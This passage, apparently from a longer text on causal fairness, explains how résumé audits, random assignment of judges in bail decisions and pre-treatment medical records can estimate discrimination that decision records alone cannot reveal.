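Kruskal suggested testing Berkeley with fake applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran a similar test on employers in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a distinctively white or Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience.

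The researchers set the counterparts of both S and D in the Berkeley model. They assigned names at random, so the names had no systematic connection with résumé quality. They also chose which employers received each application, so no fictitious applicant could avoid an employer with a reputation for discrimination.

An employer, unlike a program, can't assess the same résumé twice without remembering it, so audits of human decision-makers compare callback rates. This tests interventional fairness but not counterfactual fairness. In the 2004 study, 8.4% of employers called back more résumés with white names, and 3.5% called back more with Black names. These 3.5% did not necessarily favor Black applicants, because the résumés sent to each employer also differed in other ways.

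In a much larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Black names reduced the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points, almost the same gap as GPT-3.5-turbo's. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but this average hid differences between companies. Some favored men and others favored women, with a standard deviation across companies of 2.7 percentage points.

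The researchers aimed to send each company about 1,000 applications, enough to draw some conclusions about individual employers. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the companies identified to 5%. They also estimated that at least 7% of the jobs in the study involved discrimination against Black names.

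### What else a name signals

Experimenters can change a name, whatever one thinks about race as a cause, but names also signal social class. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected judgments from 11,530 respondents about 1,000 full names. On average, respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. The difference in perceived class between Black and white names remained when the researchers stated the person's education, although it was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

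An employer who avoids applicants with working-class names, whatever their race, could therefore appear to discriminate by race. There is some evidence against this explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rate for a name and the education of mothers who gave it to their children. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callbacks between first names associated with the same race and sex. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017) found no evidence that US legislators responded to what names signaled about socioeconomic status.

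These findings don't settle the matter, because demographic data don't capture any mistaken beliefs employers may have about a name. The results can also depend on the names used. In a survey experiment, Gaddis found that people perceived names such as Jalen and Nia as Black less often than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. An audit that used only Jalen and Nia might find a smaller gap because some employers did not realize that the applicants were Black.

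The objection has less force if employers infer an applicant's class from race. Suppose an employer assumes that a Black applicant is poorly educated and therefore rejects the application. Perceived race has still caused the rejection, and holding the employer's assumption fixed would remove part of the discrimination from the estimate. Abel and Burger (2023), in *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, found that people associated names they perceived as Black with less education and lower productivity. The same was true among people who saw the same name but disagreed about the person's race. This suggests that beliefs about race explain at least part of the class signal.

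Even with a perfect signal of race, a résumé audit would measure only callbacks. An employer might call back equal numbers of Black and white applicants but discriminate in interviews or pay. Bertrand and Mullainathan also note that many people find work through social networks, which fictitious applicants don't have. And because the researchers write the résumés, an audit cannot detect earlier discrimination that kept real applicants from gaining the experience those résumés list.

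### Random assignment of judges

Researchers can sometimes use the way courts assign cases to study bail decisions, since they can't send fictitious defendants to a hearing. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judges worked in rotation, so defendants in the same court at the same time were assigned to judges almost at random.

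In the Berkeley model, the judge takes the place of the department. Random assignment removes the hidden confounder between mediator and decision, because defendants with a particular hidden trait cannot choose a particular judge. But race is not randomly assigned, and Black and white defendants may differ in their risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, partly because of heavier policing of Black neighborhoods. A difference in a judge's release rates for Black and white defendants may therefore reflect risk.

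Arnold and colleagues compare white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that both would commit misconduct if released or neither would. They call a difference in release rates between such defendants disparate impact, after the legal doctrine. The records don't show whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so nobody can make this comparison directly.

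If a judge released every defendant, random assignment would make the misconduct rates among her white and Black defendants match the rates for all white and all Black defendants. No judge in the data was that lenient, but several released a large majority of defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the release rate and extended the curve to a 100% release rate. This gave an estimated average misconduct risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

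These averages are enough to calculate the release rates that the records hide:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 86.1% | 82.3% |

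For example, 56.3% of all white defendants were released and committed no misconduct. If 65.4% would have committed none when released, judges released 86.1% (56.3/65.4) of the white defendants who would have committed none. White defendants had higher release rates both among defendants who would have committed misconduct, by 6.0 points, and among those who would not, by 3.8 points. Weighting these differences by the average risk of all defendants gives a difference of about 4.7 points. The researchers' estimate, which adjusts for court and time, is 4.2 points out of a total gap of 6.8. By this estimate, differences in risk explain about a third of the gap.

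The extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone is an obvious weakness, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact curve. When judges release 90% of defendants, only a tenth of outcomes are unknown. By assuming the best and worst cases for those defendants, Arnold and colleagues calculate that disparate impact is between 4 and 7 points. At a release rate of 80%, the range is 2 to 9 points.

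The results also depend on the assumptions that the judge affects misconduct only through the release decision and that avoiding misconduct is the right standard for judging that decision. The main analysis counts both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct, but under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that defendants would miss court.

Disparate impact is also different from a direct effect of race. A judge might never consider race but detain everyone with two previous arrests. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, this judge will detain Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A study that changed only the defendant's race in the case file would not detect this disparity.

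### Measuring the hidden trait

Recording preparation would remove the confounder only if the measure of preparation is fair. Bol saw the same problem with citations. If professors write weaker letters for equally capable women, adjusting for the letters will hide some of the disadvantage.

Holding the letters fixed is right for testing whether the committee treated women differently from men with the same letters, but it is a mistake when the question is whether equally capable women had equal chances. Arnold and colleagues call the resulting error in their setting "included variables bias". When they adjusted for recorded traits such as criminal history and type of crime, their estimate of disparate impact fell from 4.2 to 3.5 points.

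Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, use a recorded trait to estimate how often a decision differs from the one a person deserved. Suppose a department has these admission rates:

| | Lower grades | Higher grades |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 80% |
| Women | 30% | 60% |

The method assumes that men and women with the same recorded traits are equally likely to deserve admission. It also assumes that the department never rejects a deserving man or admits an undeserving woman, and that grades affect who deserves admission but not how often the department treats people unfairly.

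Women's admission rate doubles with higher grades, so the share of applicants who deserve admission must also double. Men's rejection rate falls from 60% to 20%, so the share who don't deserve admission must fall to a third. Both conditions hold only if 40% of applicants with lower grades and 80% of those with higher grades deserve admission. The department therefore rejects a quarter of the women who deserve admission.

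The calculation's assumptions are hard to defend for Berkeley. The method assumes that men and women with the same grades are equally deserving, which is false if the women in a department are better prepared in some unrecorded way. It also assumes that the committee does not favor women, though such favoritism is one possible explanation for department A.

### Records from before a treatment existed

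Older records sometimes show outcomes that can't be observed once treatment decisions begin. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare how often patients of different racial groups received Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, among those who would have died without it. Nobody can tell which of the patients who received the drug would have died otherwise. But records from before Paxlovid became available show how often patients with particular traits died without it.

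Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and that doctors treat 50. At most ten of those 50 would have survived anyway, so doctors treated at least 40 of the 90 patients in need. The treatment rate among patients in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, however the doctors chose whom to treat. Doing the calculation separately for patients with different recorded traits can narrow the range.

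Bounding works poorly when few patients would die without treatment. If one patient in 100 would die and doctors treat ten, that patient may or may not be among the ten. The Paxlovid data were like this, and without further assumptions the bounds ruled nothing out.

Byun and colleagues added a sensitivity analysis. Their parameter γ limits how much the chance of treatment can differ between patients who would die without the drug and patients who would survive, given the same recorded traits. Among patients in need, the treatment rate was lower for Black patients than for white patients with γ up to 1.11, and lower than for Asian patients with γ up to 1.21.

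For comparison, having diabetes changed the predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. The researchers conclude that a confounder would need more influence than diabetes to explain the difference. A confounder could easily have that much influence. Doctors can see how ill a patient looks, and it would be surprising if that never changed the chance of a prescription by more than 11%.

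The method also requires risk to be stable over time, meaning that patients with the same recorded traits would be as likely to die without treatment after the drug arrived as before. New variants of the virus or growing immunity could make this false.

The target is whether doctors treat the same share of patients in need across races, which is different from the direct effect of race. Patients have to start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, so if Black patients get tested later, doctors who ignore race will treat a smaller share of the Black patients in need. A doctor could also hold Black patients to a higher standard but still treat the same share of those in need, because the Black patients had come in earlier.

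### Agreement and conflict with decision records

Experiments rarely contradict the bounds from decision records, because bounds as wide as Berkeley's are consistent with almost any result. An experiment that found a gap of three points in either direction, as in the hiring audits, would fit within those bounds but be far more informative than they are.

Estimates from experiments or additional data are more likely to conflict with analyses that assume there are no hidden differences. In New York, the raw gap in release rates and the estimate of disparate impact both favored white defendants, but the raw gap overstated the disparate impact. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, quotas designed to remove the raw gap produced a small disparate impact against white defendants.

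Experiments can also provide evidence that a system is close to fair, which the records of a university with many departments can't do. Before adding more hiring comparisons, Vohra and Ravikiran set 0.067 places as the threshold for a meaningful ranking penalty. With the added data, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. The additional data narrowed the possible penalty toward zero, though only for the models and type of test they used.

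Some studies appear to conflict because they measure different things. An employer might find from an experiment that changing the names on résumés never affects its software's decisions, and from its records that it hires Black applicants less often than white applicants who would do the job equally well. Both findings can be true if the software relies on experience that Black applicants had less opportunity to get. The employer can use the experiment to answer an accusation that the software responds to names, but not an accusation that its hiring criteria are unfair.

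It is too late to run an experiment on Berkeley's 1973 admissions, because fake applications sent now would test today's committees. The best remaining source would be the old application files, if they still exist, with the letters and grades that the committees read.
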